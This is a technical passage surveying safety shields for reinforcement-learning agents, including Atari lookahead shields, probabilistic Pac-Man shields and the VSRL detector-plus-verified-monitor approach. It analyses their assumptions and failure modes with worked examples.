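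### What the shield prevented

With $H = 5$, DQN and IQN, the two agents that Giacobbe and Kroening report on in detail, satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 runs. According to the introduction, three steps were already enough to fix the simple properties. This fits the definition of a shallow property if each step lasts four frames, because three steps cover 12 frames, more than the required 10.

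A poster by Giacobbe and Kroening gives averages across agents for four shallow properties: overheating in Assault, stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk, a fuel rule in Gravitar and surfacing too early in Seaquest. Without the shield, the share of safe runs was 5%, 20%, 40% or 86%, depending on the property. With the shield, it was 100% for all four.

Even with the shield, the DQN agent had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and the IQN agent had none for 21. An extended abstract by Giacobbe and Kroening covers six sets of agents and 42 properties, 34 of which it classes as difficult. The shield reduced the number of difficult properties that no agent satisfied only from 23 to 22.

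The shield did fix some difficult properties that an agent already satisfied in most runs. Such an agent probably rarely gets into positions it cannot escape, so its few failures are more likely to be last-moment mistakes that a short search can catch.

These counts may understate the shield's effect because a run counts as unsafe after a single violation, however many others the shield prevented. If an agent lost four lives per game without the shield and one with it, the share of safe runs would be 0% in both cases. The published figures don't distinguish this case from one in which the shield made no difference. Even so, they don't support the paper's conclusion that the shield improves the safety of all agents across all games.

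A short search cannot prevent failures that appear long after the action that caused them. In Bowling, hundreds of frames pass between a throw and a miss. When the agent is about to make a bad throw, the shield simulates five steps, finds the ball still rolling and allows the throw. By the time the miss is within range, every path is unsafe, even though the agent has been bounded safe the whole time.

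To judge the throw, the shield would have to look ahead until the ball reaches the pins. If that takes 200 frames, the horizon is 50 decisions, and even two useful actions per decision give $2^{50}$ paths, or about $10^{15}$. The trained agents didn't need help with this rule, because they all hit at least one pin with every throw. But the same delay applies to the much stricter rule that every throw must be a strike.

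Giacobbe and Kroening had expected safe play to help agents score, but the shielded agents earned only marginally more reward on average. They suggest that training for reward doesn't remove the violations because an agent gains little by avoiding them. However, the result is weak evidence about violations that the shield didn't prevent, since an agent that stopped losing lives altogether might well score much more.

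### When one action has several outcomes

The shield relies on the game being deterministic. Each action then has only one possible outcome, so simulating it once shows exactly what will happen. The experiments kept the games deterministic, varying only the number of initial "no operation" actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that even this variation has no effect in Freeway. The 30 Freeway runs may therefore provide little more information than a single run.

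Machado and colleagues show how much a program can gain from determinism. They tested the Brute, an algorithm that records which sequences of actions scored well and repeats the best one. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN still averaged 3,123. The bounded-prescience shield relies on the same assumption as the Brute, that a sequence of actions will have the same result when repeated, though they didn't test a shield.

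If the agent chooses action $a$ under sticky actions, the action that the emulator executes is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the usual value, $\varsigma = 0.25$, was the highest at which human testers noticed no delay. It is also the default in the current version of the Atari environments, so anyone who tests the shield there with standard settings has to account for it.

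The emulator makes this random choice at every frame until the new action takes hold. In a decision that lasts four frames, the new action can start in the first, second, third or fourth frame, or not at all, with probabilities of 75%, 19%, 4.7%, 1.2% and 0.4%. A bird that has been going up may therefore keep going up for as many as four frames after the agent tells it to wait, which may take it into the next lane.

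One safe path is then no longer enough, because the agent cannot choose which path the game will take. After every possible outcome of an action, the agent must have a next action that is safe whatever its outcome, and so on for $H$ steps. This is the gridworld condition, $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_{H-1}$, and the problem is again a game against an environment that can produce any possible outcome. The state must also include the last action executed, because that action may repeat.

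The tree grows accordingly. With up to five outcomes per action, it has up to $(18 \times 5)^5$ paths, or about 5.9 billion. Random frame skips give three outcomes per action and up to $(18 \times 3)^5$ paths, about 459 million. (The settings listed in the Farama Foundation's *Environments* amount to skips of two to four frames instead of three to five, which makes no difference to the count.)

A shield that requires the agent to survive every possible outcome can also be too strict. The chance that the old action keeps repeating for 20 frames is about one in a trillion. In Q*bert, the player jumps around a pyramid and loses a life by falling off. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can jump towards the edge and then switch to "no operation" before it lands, because the jump will very probably not continue. The strict shield would have to forbid that jump. A designer can instead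 accept a small probability of violation, but the shield then no longer guarantees safety even for the next $H$ steps.

Listing all the outcomes of a sticky action is at least possible. The randomness affects only which actions reach the emulator, so the shield can switch it off in the simulation and play out each of the five cases. Where a program cannot do this, it has to repeat the action and see what happens. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the number of repeats as

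$$\mathrm{rep}(c,p) = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the rarest outcome and $c$ is the desired probability of seeing it at least once. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, this gives 22 repeats. For the rarest outcome of a sticky action, with $p = 1/256$, it gives 589 repeats of every action in every state. Even then, the chance of seeing the rarest outcome at all five steps of one path is only $0.9^5$, or 59%.

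Researchers who test a shield with sticky actions also have to decide whether it should restore the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, along with the game state. Plangym, a software library for planning in game environments, can save an Atari state with or without the seed. If the shield restores the seed, the simulation makes the same random choices as the real game, and the search reveals in advance which actions will stick. The shield would then look better at handling randomness than it is.

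### Other uses of the search

Tappler and colleagues used a similar search to test agents instead of shielding them. Their program plays Super Mario Bros. by trying one action after another and backing up whenever Mario loses a life, until it completes the level. From the places where it backed up, they identify what they call boundary states, in which Mario can still survive but one wrong action makes failure certain. The search took a few minutes on a laptop.

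Trained agents then played from these states for 40 steps, ten times per state. The agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38% of these tests, while an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. This test is harder than starting the game after a few "no operation" actions, because each run begins close to a fatal mistake.

The search used only running and jumping to the right, so it may have missed escapes that require moving left. This matters little for a test, because the agents start from states in which the search found a way to survive. But a shield built on the same search would block some safe actions.

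*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes UCT, but follows only actions that lead to recoverable states, from which a backup policy can still keep the system safe. This addresses the trap at the end of the horizon, because the agent can always switch to the backup policy after the simulated steps. The method requires a backup policy that keeps the system safe, which nobody has for most Atari games.

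The *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervenes when a simulation of the next $N$ steps shows that the agent's action is unsafe. It then uses the simulation to look for the replacement with the best expected reward, whereas Giacobbe and Kroening rely on the agent's own ranking. The model can be a simulation engine, as in Atari, but the method stores a value for each state-action pair in a table. This is practical for a gridworld, but an Atari game has far too many states.

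### An exact copy of the game

The bounded-prescience shield protects agents that play from pixels, but it copies the current state from the emulator instead of inferring it from the screen. This rules out errors in estimating the state, such as the position of a car. Some of its labelling functions do read the screen, though, and a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

In exchange, the shield needs a perfect simulator for as long as the agent plays. He et al. list this as a disadvantage, especially when the simulation takes a lot of computation, and replace the emulator with a model that the agent learns. A robot would face a further problem, because nobody can save the state of the real world and load it into a simulator. The robot would first have to estimate the positions and speeds of everything around it from its sensors, and any error would carry over into every simulated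 path.

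## Hand-written models of the game that bypass the pixels

A designer who knows a game's rules can write them as a model and compute a shield from it before play begins. During play, the shield needs only the current state in the model's terms, such as the squares occupied by the player and its opponents, and not the emulator or the screen. The agent can still learn from images, because the shield doesn't use the agent's observations.

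*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) builds a shield of this kind for Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and loses when a ghost catches it. The shield uses estimates of how likely each ghost move is to block actions that are much riskier than the safest one. A classical shield has to guard against every possible ghost move, however unlikely. Several ghosts may be able to trap the player from almost anywhere, which would leave a classical shield with no winning region to defend.

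### A model of the ghosts

The model represents the maze as a graph, with positions as nodes and possible moves as edges. Jansen and colleagues watched each ghost in small mazes and counted its moves. They recorded Pac-Man's position only roughly, as a zone seen from the ghost, such as near or far, north or south. They assume that a ghost behaves in much the same way wherever Pac-Man is within a zone. This reduces the amount of play they have to watch and lets them reuse the counts in larger mazes. If $h(e,c)$ is the number of times a ghost at node $v$ took edge $e$ while Pac-Man was in zone $c$, the model gives that edge the probability

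$$B(e \mid v,c) = \frac{h(e,c)}{\sum_{e' \text{ from } v} h(e',c)}.$$

A ghost that went north 30 times, east 15 times and west 5 times thus gets probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

The model contains whose turn it is and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, but leaves out the dots. Dots affect the score but can't harm the player, and each one would double the number of states. In the classic maze, leaving them out reduces the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

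### The risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the next $H$ steps if Pac-Man takes this action and then plays as safely as possible. Let $V_i(s)$ be the lowest probability of capture within $i$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For a safe state, $V_0(s) = 0$ and

$$V_i(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{i-1}(s').$$

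The risk of action $a$ is then

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{H-1}(s').$$

This calculation extends the deletion from the gridworld. The states with $V_i(s) = 0$ are exactly those that remain after $i$ rounds of deletion, and the other states get a positive value instead of being deleted. Jansen and colleagues use a horizon of 10 steps and run the calculation in Storm, a model checker, which is a program that computes such probabilities from a model.

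The shield allows action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{risk}(s,a'),$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows everything. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 40% risk, the shield therefore also allows one with 75%. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 1%. At least one action always passes, so the agent never runs out of moves. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues temporarily lower $\delta$ to give it more room.

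Even without the dots, $10^{12}$ states are too many to analyse at once. Jansen and colleagues compute each state's risks separately, ignore ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within the horizon, and analyse the remaining ghosts one at a time. They then combine the risks as if they were independent, so risks of 10% and 20% give a combined risk of 28%.

This last shortcut can understate the danger. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor and a ghost approaches from each end. Pac-Man can escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so the risk calculated for each ghost is zero. The combined risk is then also zero, although Pac-Man is trapped. The error arises even though the ghosts move independently, because each risk is calculated for a different escape route and Pac-Man can take only one.

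### What happened in the mazes

Jansen and colleagues trained agents for 300 games in each of four mazes. Agents gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without → with shield | Games won without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
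| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

The paper doesn't count violations separately, but a game ends only when Pac-Man clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so every game the agent didn't win was a violation. By this count, ghosts caught the shielded agent in 16%, 60%, 93% and practically 100% of games.

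In the largest maze, the shield delayed capture but did not prevent it. With the 500 points lost at the end of each game added back, the agent collected about 371 points before capture without the shield and 840 with it. Counting violations per step would probably show an improvement that the win rate does not.

Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses against three or four ghosts to the 10-step horizon, which is too short to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. Treating each ghost separately may also contribute, since it can miss an encirclement even within those 10 steps. Jansen and colleagues don't explain why a single ghost still won 16% of games. Possible causes include errors in the ghost model and lowering $\delta$ when the agent stalls.

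The agent learned from three hand-made features instead of pixels: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. An agent that learned from images could use the same shield, but the study doesn't show how well it would play.

### When a proof about the model holds for the game

As in the gridworld, the proof holds only if the model includes every transition that can really happen. For a hand-written model, this requirement can be stated exactly. Write $\alpha(s)$ for the model state that represents the real state $s$. A classical shield for the model also protects the real game under two conditions. The model must label $\alpha(s)$ unsafe whenever $s$ is unsafe, and every real transition must have a counterpart in the model:

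$$\text{if action } a \text{ can lead from } s \text{ to } s', \text{ then } \alpha(s') \in \mathrm{Post}(\alpha(s),a).$$

The gridworld proof then also applies to the game, because every real outcome of an allowed action has a counterpart in the winning region $W$. Transitions in the model that never happen in the game only make the shield stricter.

A shield's safety proof fails if the model omits a transition that can occur in the game. Suppose the model leaves out a ghost's ability to reverse in a corridor. Pac-Man is on square 1 of a long corridor, and a ghost on square 3 is moving right, away from it. If Pac-Man moves to square 2, the only outcome in the model is that the ghost moves to square 4. Following the ghost along the corridor therefore has zero risk in the model, and even the strictest shield allows it.

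In the real game, the ghost can turn around, move from square 3 to square 2, and catch Pac-Man immediately after a move that the shield approved. If the ghost reverses with 5% probability at each step, following it for 10 steps ends in capture about 40% of the time. The calculation on the model is correct, but $\mathrm{Post}(\alpha(s),a)$ does not include the real outcome.

The ghost model of Jansen and colleagues can have this fault even if nobody writes a wrong rule, because it assigns probability zero to any edge that the ghost never took while they watched. If the ghost reverses 5% of the time, there is an 8% chance that 50 observations will include no reversal.

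The model for a probabilistic shield must include every transition, and its probabilities must match the game's unless the shield allows for the error. If reversals have a probability of 1% in the model and 5% in the game, all the computed risks may be wrong.

### A limit on each action does not limit the whole game

Even with a perfect model, the Pac-Man rule sets no limit on the total risk of a game. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) shows this with a chain of three states. In each of the first two, the agent can either move on safely or take a risky action that fails 10% of the time. The last state has a 10% chance of failure whatever the agent does. The risk of eventually failing is 10% with the safest play and 19% with one risky action. A shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows the risky action both times, so the total risk can reach 27.1%. In a chain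 with ten such choices, the same shield would allow a total risk of 69%.

They also prove that, for probabilistic safety, no shield can in general both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room contains one fatal action, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. If the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield can't distinguish between these policies because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the second.

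Heck and colleagues tested a variant of the rule that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. On a power-management task with a limit of 1%, this shield allowed every action, and the agent failed with a probability of 47.9%, the same as without a shield. A shield that kept track of earlier choices held the probability to 1% and still allowed 79% of the agent's actions. In a drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, a shield of this kind allowed 66% of actions, compared with 21% for a classical shield.

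### Exporting the model from the game's own description

A tool can reduce the danger of missing transitions by generating the model from the same description as the game. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) does this for MiniGrid, a popular library of small gridworlds. Its extension, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles, opponents and sticky actions. One command exports the environment as a model in PRISM, a language that model checkers can read. The model then matches the game as long as the export program is correct.

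A second program, TempestPy, computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. Its shield allows an action if the risk is at most a fixed threshold, such as 1%, whereas the Pac-Man study used a ratio. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones. During training, the agent receives an action mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden.

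Pranger and Könighofer tested the shield in two environments and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents had few violations, while the unshielded agent fell into the lava throughout training, even after it had learned to reach the goal fairly reliably. They plot the violations as curves and don't give totals.

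Both thresholds permit some risk with every action, so a few violations are to be expected. An action that ends in lava 1% of the time and otherwise leads to a completely safe tile always passes the 1% test. An agent that took 30 such actions in one episode would have about a 26% chance of landing in lava.

In the second environment, an opponent patrols a fixed route, and the threshold is zero. The exported model leaves out the route and represents the opponent as a player trying to catch the agent. The model therefore includes many moves the real opponent never makes, which is the harmless kind of mismatch. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent.

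TempestPy has to list every state of the model, so it works only for small state spaces. It also can't export a model from an Atari cartridge, so a designer would have to write the model by hand.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

For models whose probabilities are estimated from data, several papers from 2026 replace each estimate with an interval and compute the shield for the worst case within these intervals.

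Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a shield keeps the risk in the real environment below the chosen limit if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. This condition is the probabilistic counterpart of requiring every real transition to appear in the model. In their experiments, they calculate the intervals so that the condition holds with 95% confidence.

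If the ghost doesn't reverse in 50 observations, counting alone gives a reversal probability of zero. A 95% interval of the type Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use runs from 0 to 7.1%, which includes the true value of 5%. After 1,000 observations without a reversal, the upper end would be about 0.4%, but it never reaches zero, so data alone can't show that a transition is impossible. To rule out unseen transitions, the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume that every existing one has some minimum probability.

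Their shield also limits the risk of the whole run by giving the agent a risk budget. In the three-state chain with a limit of 20%, a risky first action leaves a budget of about 11% for the rest of the run. A second risky action would need 19%, so the agent can't simply take it. If the first action is safe, the full 20% remains and the second may be risky. The agent must also specify in advance how it will divide its budget among the possible next states. This solves the problem of the two rooms, because an agent that assigns its whole budget to the first room has none left for the second.

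Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including Pac-Man. Their shields met the required safety level in every case they could evaluate. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet it when data were scarce, including on Pac-Man. With too few samples, however, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit, and none could be built for slippery Pac-Man. The measured rates come from only 15 test games per trained agent, with three agents per setting, so the safety claim rests mainly on the proof. The proof allows violations up to the limit, so any that remain are consistent with it.

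Other methods use data collected beforehand or during training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from a fixed set of recorded play, which avoids the risk of collecting more. The designer must supply the list of possible transitions and unsafe states. The shield evaluates each state without counting the risks already taken, so it doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

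Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that the possible transitions are known, but they estimate the transition probabilities while the agent learns and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. In 5% of steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks a random action. Otherwise, a shield based on little data would block some safe actions, and the agent would never collect the data needed to unblock them. These unshielded steps cause some safety violations during training.

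The trained policies also had violations, although they no longer made random moves. With a horizon of 100 steps, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe in an aircraft task, 4.4% in a task about passing a predator, 4.0% in a task near a gravity well and 3.7% in a field of sinkholes. None were unsafe in a fifth task, a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Without a shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe in the road task and 99.2% in the gravity well task.

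Part of the remaining risk comes from the estimates. In the aircraft task, the agent visits profitable states more often, which narrows their intervals and makes them look safer than states it has barely explored. The shield then keeps the agent on an imperfect route. But near the gravity well, even a shield with the true probabilities left 4.5% of episodes unsafe, so better estimates would not remove the violations. That shield, too, permits a 5% risk from each state and ignores risks already taken.

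The horizon had a larger effect. Near the gravity well, the share of unsafe episodes and the average reward both fell as Brorholt and colleagues lengthened it:

| Horizon (steps) | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 12 | 33.3% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

On the roads, the agent chooses a road once and then travels for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the shield let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same share as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. The conveyor belt has the same structure. The result supports Jansen and colleagues' explanation for the losses in the larger Pac-Man mazes.

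### The state that a camera does not supply

All these shields use the game's symbolic state to look up which actions to allow. In Pac-Man, that state is the exact position of every character, which the game software supplies directly but a camera does not.

Outside MiniGridSafe, TempestPy requires the user to write a function that translates each observation into values for the model's variables. This is easy if the observation already contains coordinates. If it is an image, the function has to find every ghost, and the guarantee depends on it finding them correctly. Reading the positions from the console's memory, as OCAtari does, would again bypass the pixels.

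Because the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, a translation function that uses only the current image can miss one. The shield would then look up the risk for a maze without that ghost and could let Pac-Man walk into the ghost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) therefore describes shields that take noisy sensor readings as input instead of requiring an exact state.

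## Object detectors feeding a proved safety monitor

A shield can read positions from the screen with an object detector, a neural network that lists the objects in an image and their locations. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) introduced Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), which combines such a detector with a safety rule that has a computer-checked proof.

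Before each action, the detector extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects from the image. Given those positions, a formula called the monitor classes each action as safe or unsafe. If the agent chooses an action classed as unsafe, VSRL replaces it with a random one classed as safe. The agent learns from the whole image using PPO, a common learning algorithm, so the detector doesn't need to extract anything that affects only the reward.

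### A detector trained on pasted pictures

Hunt and colleagues train the detector without labelling any frames by hand. They start with one picture of each object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background in random places, sometimes rotated or mirrored, and records where it put them. It makes new images for every training batch.

The detector divides the image into cells of 4×4 pixels. For each cell and each type of object, it computes the probability that such an object has its centre there. It reports an object if this probability is at least 50% and no neighbouring cell has a higher one. Two further outputs correct for the coarseness of the cells. Because the scenes are simple, the detector uses only the first part of a standard image-recognition network, and it works on greyscale images.

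Hunt and colleagues keep the version of the detector that does best on 5,000 more images made in the same way, so they select for skill at finding pasted pictures. Neither this paper nor the conference version published a year later (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the detector is wrong during play, or by how much.

The images a detector sees during play may well look much like its training images. IBM's *vsrl framework*, the code released with the method, includes the picture files used to draw the environments, so the detector can train on them. For more complex scenes, such as real-world ones, IBM considers a good pre-trained detector essential.

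### A braking rule with a proof

Hunt and colleagues describe the allowed actions with a formula, because positions and speeds vary continuously and a designer can't delete unsafe states one by one as in a gridworld. They prove the formula correct in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for programs that control moving objects.

Their introductory example is a point moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Think of it as a car with speed $v$ and maximum braking $B$ that chooses a new acceleration $a$ at least every $T$ seconds. With $d$ for the measured gap and $\varepsilon$ for the margin that covers measurement errors, the monitor allows acceleration $a$ if

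$$2B(d-\varepsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv).$$

This is a calculation of stopping distance. If the car accelerates for $T$ seconds, it covers $vT + aT^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + aT$. Braking from that speed takes another $(v+aT)^2/(2B)$. The two distances together must be less than $d - \varepsilon$, and multiplying by $2B$ gives the condition above. (The papers write the gap as the car's position minus the obstacle's. With the car driving towards larger values, it has to be the other way round.)

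If a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, it covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it then needs another 10.40 m to stop, for a total of 11.41 m. With a margin of 1 m, the monitor allows the acceleration only if the measured gap exceeds 12.41 m.

To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, it is enough to show that it can always still stop, which is the condition

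$$2B(d-\varepsilon) > v^2.$$

The car must satisfy this condition at the start. As long as the condition holds, the gap is larger than $\varepsilon$, because $v^2$ can't be negative. Every allowed action preserves the condition, because the monitor only allows actions that leave enough room to brake at the end of the interval, and braking earlier takes less room. The car always has an allowed action, because for full braking, $a = -B$, the last term of the monitor's formula is zero, which leaves the stopping condition itself.

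The stopping condition serves as the winning region $W$, written as one formula instead of a list of states. The proof holds for any speed, braking power and time step. During play, the monitor only has to evaluate the formula, which takes very little time even with many objects.

The proof takes most of the work, because no algorithm can settle every problem of this kind and someone has to guide the prover. For their experiments, Hunt and colleagues reused models of cruise control and obstacle avoidance that other researchers had already verified. IBM adds that designers often have to translate the proved constraints into Python by hand. A mistake in that translation would make the shield wrong even if the proof is correct.

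### Four assumptions

The safety guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its true position.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, it always has another one available.
3. The model of the environment's motion includes every movement that can happen.
4. The model of the agent's control includes everything the agent's actions can do.

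In 2020, Hunt and colleagues called these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". In the 2021 version, they call the assumption about detector errors "strong". They explain that no method can verify such a bound for an object detector, and that there is no compelling evidence that detectors fail only in this way. They keep the assumption because safety can't be guaranteed without some assumption about the errors.

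Even if the assumption holds, $\varepsilon$ has to cover the errors in two positions, the car's and the obstacle's, because the gap depends on both. A detector that is accurate to 1 m per object can place the car 1 m too far back and the obstacle 1 m too far ahead. The estimated gap is then 2 m too long, so the designer has to use a margin of 2 m. The braking example therefore assumes that each position is accurate to $\varepsilon/2$.

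In an Atari game, sticky actions could break the assumption about control. Suppose the detector is exact, the gap is 12.5 m and the monitor allows the car to accelerate. At the next decision the car should brake, but the game repeats the acceleration. After two intervals the car has covered 2.04 m and reached 10.4 m/s. It needs another 10.82 m to stop, for a total of 12.86 m, so it hits the obstacle.

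### A theorem about the detector's output

The safety theorem proves that every state the detector reports is safe, written $\mathrm{safe}(\psi(s))$, where $s$ is the image and $\psi$ is the detector. A detector that froze and kept reporting the state from the first frame would satisfy this condition even as the car drove into the obstacle.

The proof uses the facts that the first reported state meets the starting conditions and that each later reported state follows from the previous one according to the model. The error bound $\varepsilon$ is needed only after the proof, to relate the reported state to the true one. The safety rule requires the reported gap to be larger than $\varepsilon$, so if the reading is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the true gap is larger than zero.

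Hunt and colleagues state the assumption about motion for reported positions, so it also depends on the detector. Suppose the true gap is 11.6 m and the detector reports 12.5 m, an error of 0.9 m, which is within the margin. The monitor allows the car to accelerate. A tenth of a second later the true gap is 10.59 m, and the detector reports it exactly. The car moved only 1.01 m, but the reported gap shrank by 1.91 m, which is impossible under the model of motion.

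At 10.2 m/s, full braking passes the monitor only if the reported gap exceeds 11.40 m. At 10.59 m no action passes, so VSRL has no action to choose. The car is still safe if it brakes fully, since it needs 10.40 m to stop. A designer can fix this by adding a rule to brake fully whenever no action passes. With that rule, errors within the margin can't cause a crash in this example, even if they change from frame to frame.

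A second theorem concerns the reward: the shield doesn't stop an agent from learning the best safe policy.

### A reading that is too long

Suppose the detector overstates the gap by 2 m, twice the margin. The car is driving at 10 m/s, 10.5 m from the obstacle, and full braking would stop it in 10 m. But the detector reports a gap of 12.5 m, which is more than 12.41 m, so the monitor allows the car to accelerate.

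A tenth of a second later, the car is 9.49 m from the obstacle and moving at 10.2 m/s. The detector reports 11.49 m, and the monitor now allows almost nothing but full braking. The car needs 10.40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s, although the monitor's calculation was correct for every gap it received.

Errors in speed can do more harm than errors in position. In three of Hunt and colleagues' four environments, the agent has a speed and a heading, and they avoid the problem by assuming that separate sensors measure both. With only an Atari screen, a program would have to calculate speed from positions in successive frames. If two positions a tenth of a second apart are each off by 5 cm in opposite directions, the calculated speed is off by 1 m/s. A car that appears to move at 10 m/s but is really moving at 11 m/s needs 12.1 m to stop instead of 10 m, and the 2.1 m difference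 exceeds the 1 m margin.

### Objects the detector misses

No value of $\varepsilon$ covers a missed object, because $\varepsilon$ bounds the distance between an object's reported and true positions, and a missed object has no reported position. If the detector gives a hazard a probability of 49%, for example, it leaves the hazard off its list of objects. The monitor checks the agent's action only against hazards on the list, so if the list is empty, it allows every action.

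The 2020 version also assumes that the designer knows the maximum number of objects. That doesn't help catch missed detections, because a miss only lowers the count. If the designer knew the exact number instead, the shield could respond to a miss. For example, if a level always has three hazards and the detector reports two, the shield could brake until the detector reports all three again.

Comparing successive frames could also reveal a missed object. VSRL builds on an earlier method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, which has a second monitor that checks whether the observed motion fits the model. If hazards can't vanish in the model, this check would fail as soon as the detector lost one. VSRL uses only the monitor for actions. Even with both monitors, a hazard that the detector never finds would go unnoticed.

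The opposite error, reporting a hazard that isn't there, leaves the agent with no allowed action if the reported hazard is closer than the car's stopping distance.

Recent safety filters for robots have the same weakness. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) limits its safety claim to a fixed list of objects and treats detecting other hazards as outside its scope. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports collisions despite its filter. The causes it lists include sensor noise that makes obstacles look smaller than they are and a tracker that confuses objects when one hides another.

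### Results in four simple environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with unshielded PPO in four environments:

- In XO, a plus sign collects Xs and has to avoid Os.
- In the cruise-control task, a car must follow another at a fixed distance without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In the goal-finding task, the agent steers around red circles to reach a green one, and hitting a red circle ends the episode.
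- In the "pointmesses" task, the agent collects blue Xs that stand for messes and then goes to a goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes appear in its place.

The last task tests whether an agent will break a rule to earn more reward. Hitting an obstacle makes a new mess, and the agent is rewarded for cleaning it up, so it can gain reward by hitting obstacles. In IBM's version, the agent is a robot vacuum cleaner that must not break vases.

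The table gives the total number of unsafe actions during training and the final reward. All figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO (2020 version) | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| XO (2021 version) | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
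| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

Hunt and colleagues don't explain why the XO figures changed between the two versions. The other figures are the same in both.

According to the text, VSRL never encountered an unsafe state, whereas a median of zero alone would allow violations in some runs. Shielding reduced reward very little, and in cruise control the shielded agent scored much higher. Both agents struggled to learn goal finding and pointmesses at all, so those two comparisons provide little evidence about how shielding affects reward.

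The papers also don't specify whether unsafe actions are counted from the true positions or the detected ones. With detected positions, the count would always be zero, because VSRL executes only actions that pass the monitor. In goal finding, at least, a collision ends the episode, so the environment itself registers it.

If the count is based on true positions, the detector was accurate enough for these scenes. They are very easy to process because they contain only a few simple shapes against a fixed background. Each type of object always has the same size, so the detector doesn't estimate sizes. Its errors may have been far smaller than the margin, but Hunt and colleagues report neither the errors nor the value of $\varepsilon$.

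### Finding objects in Atari frames

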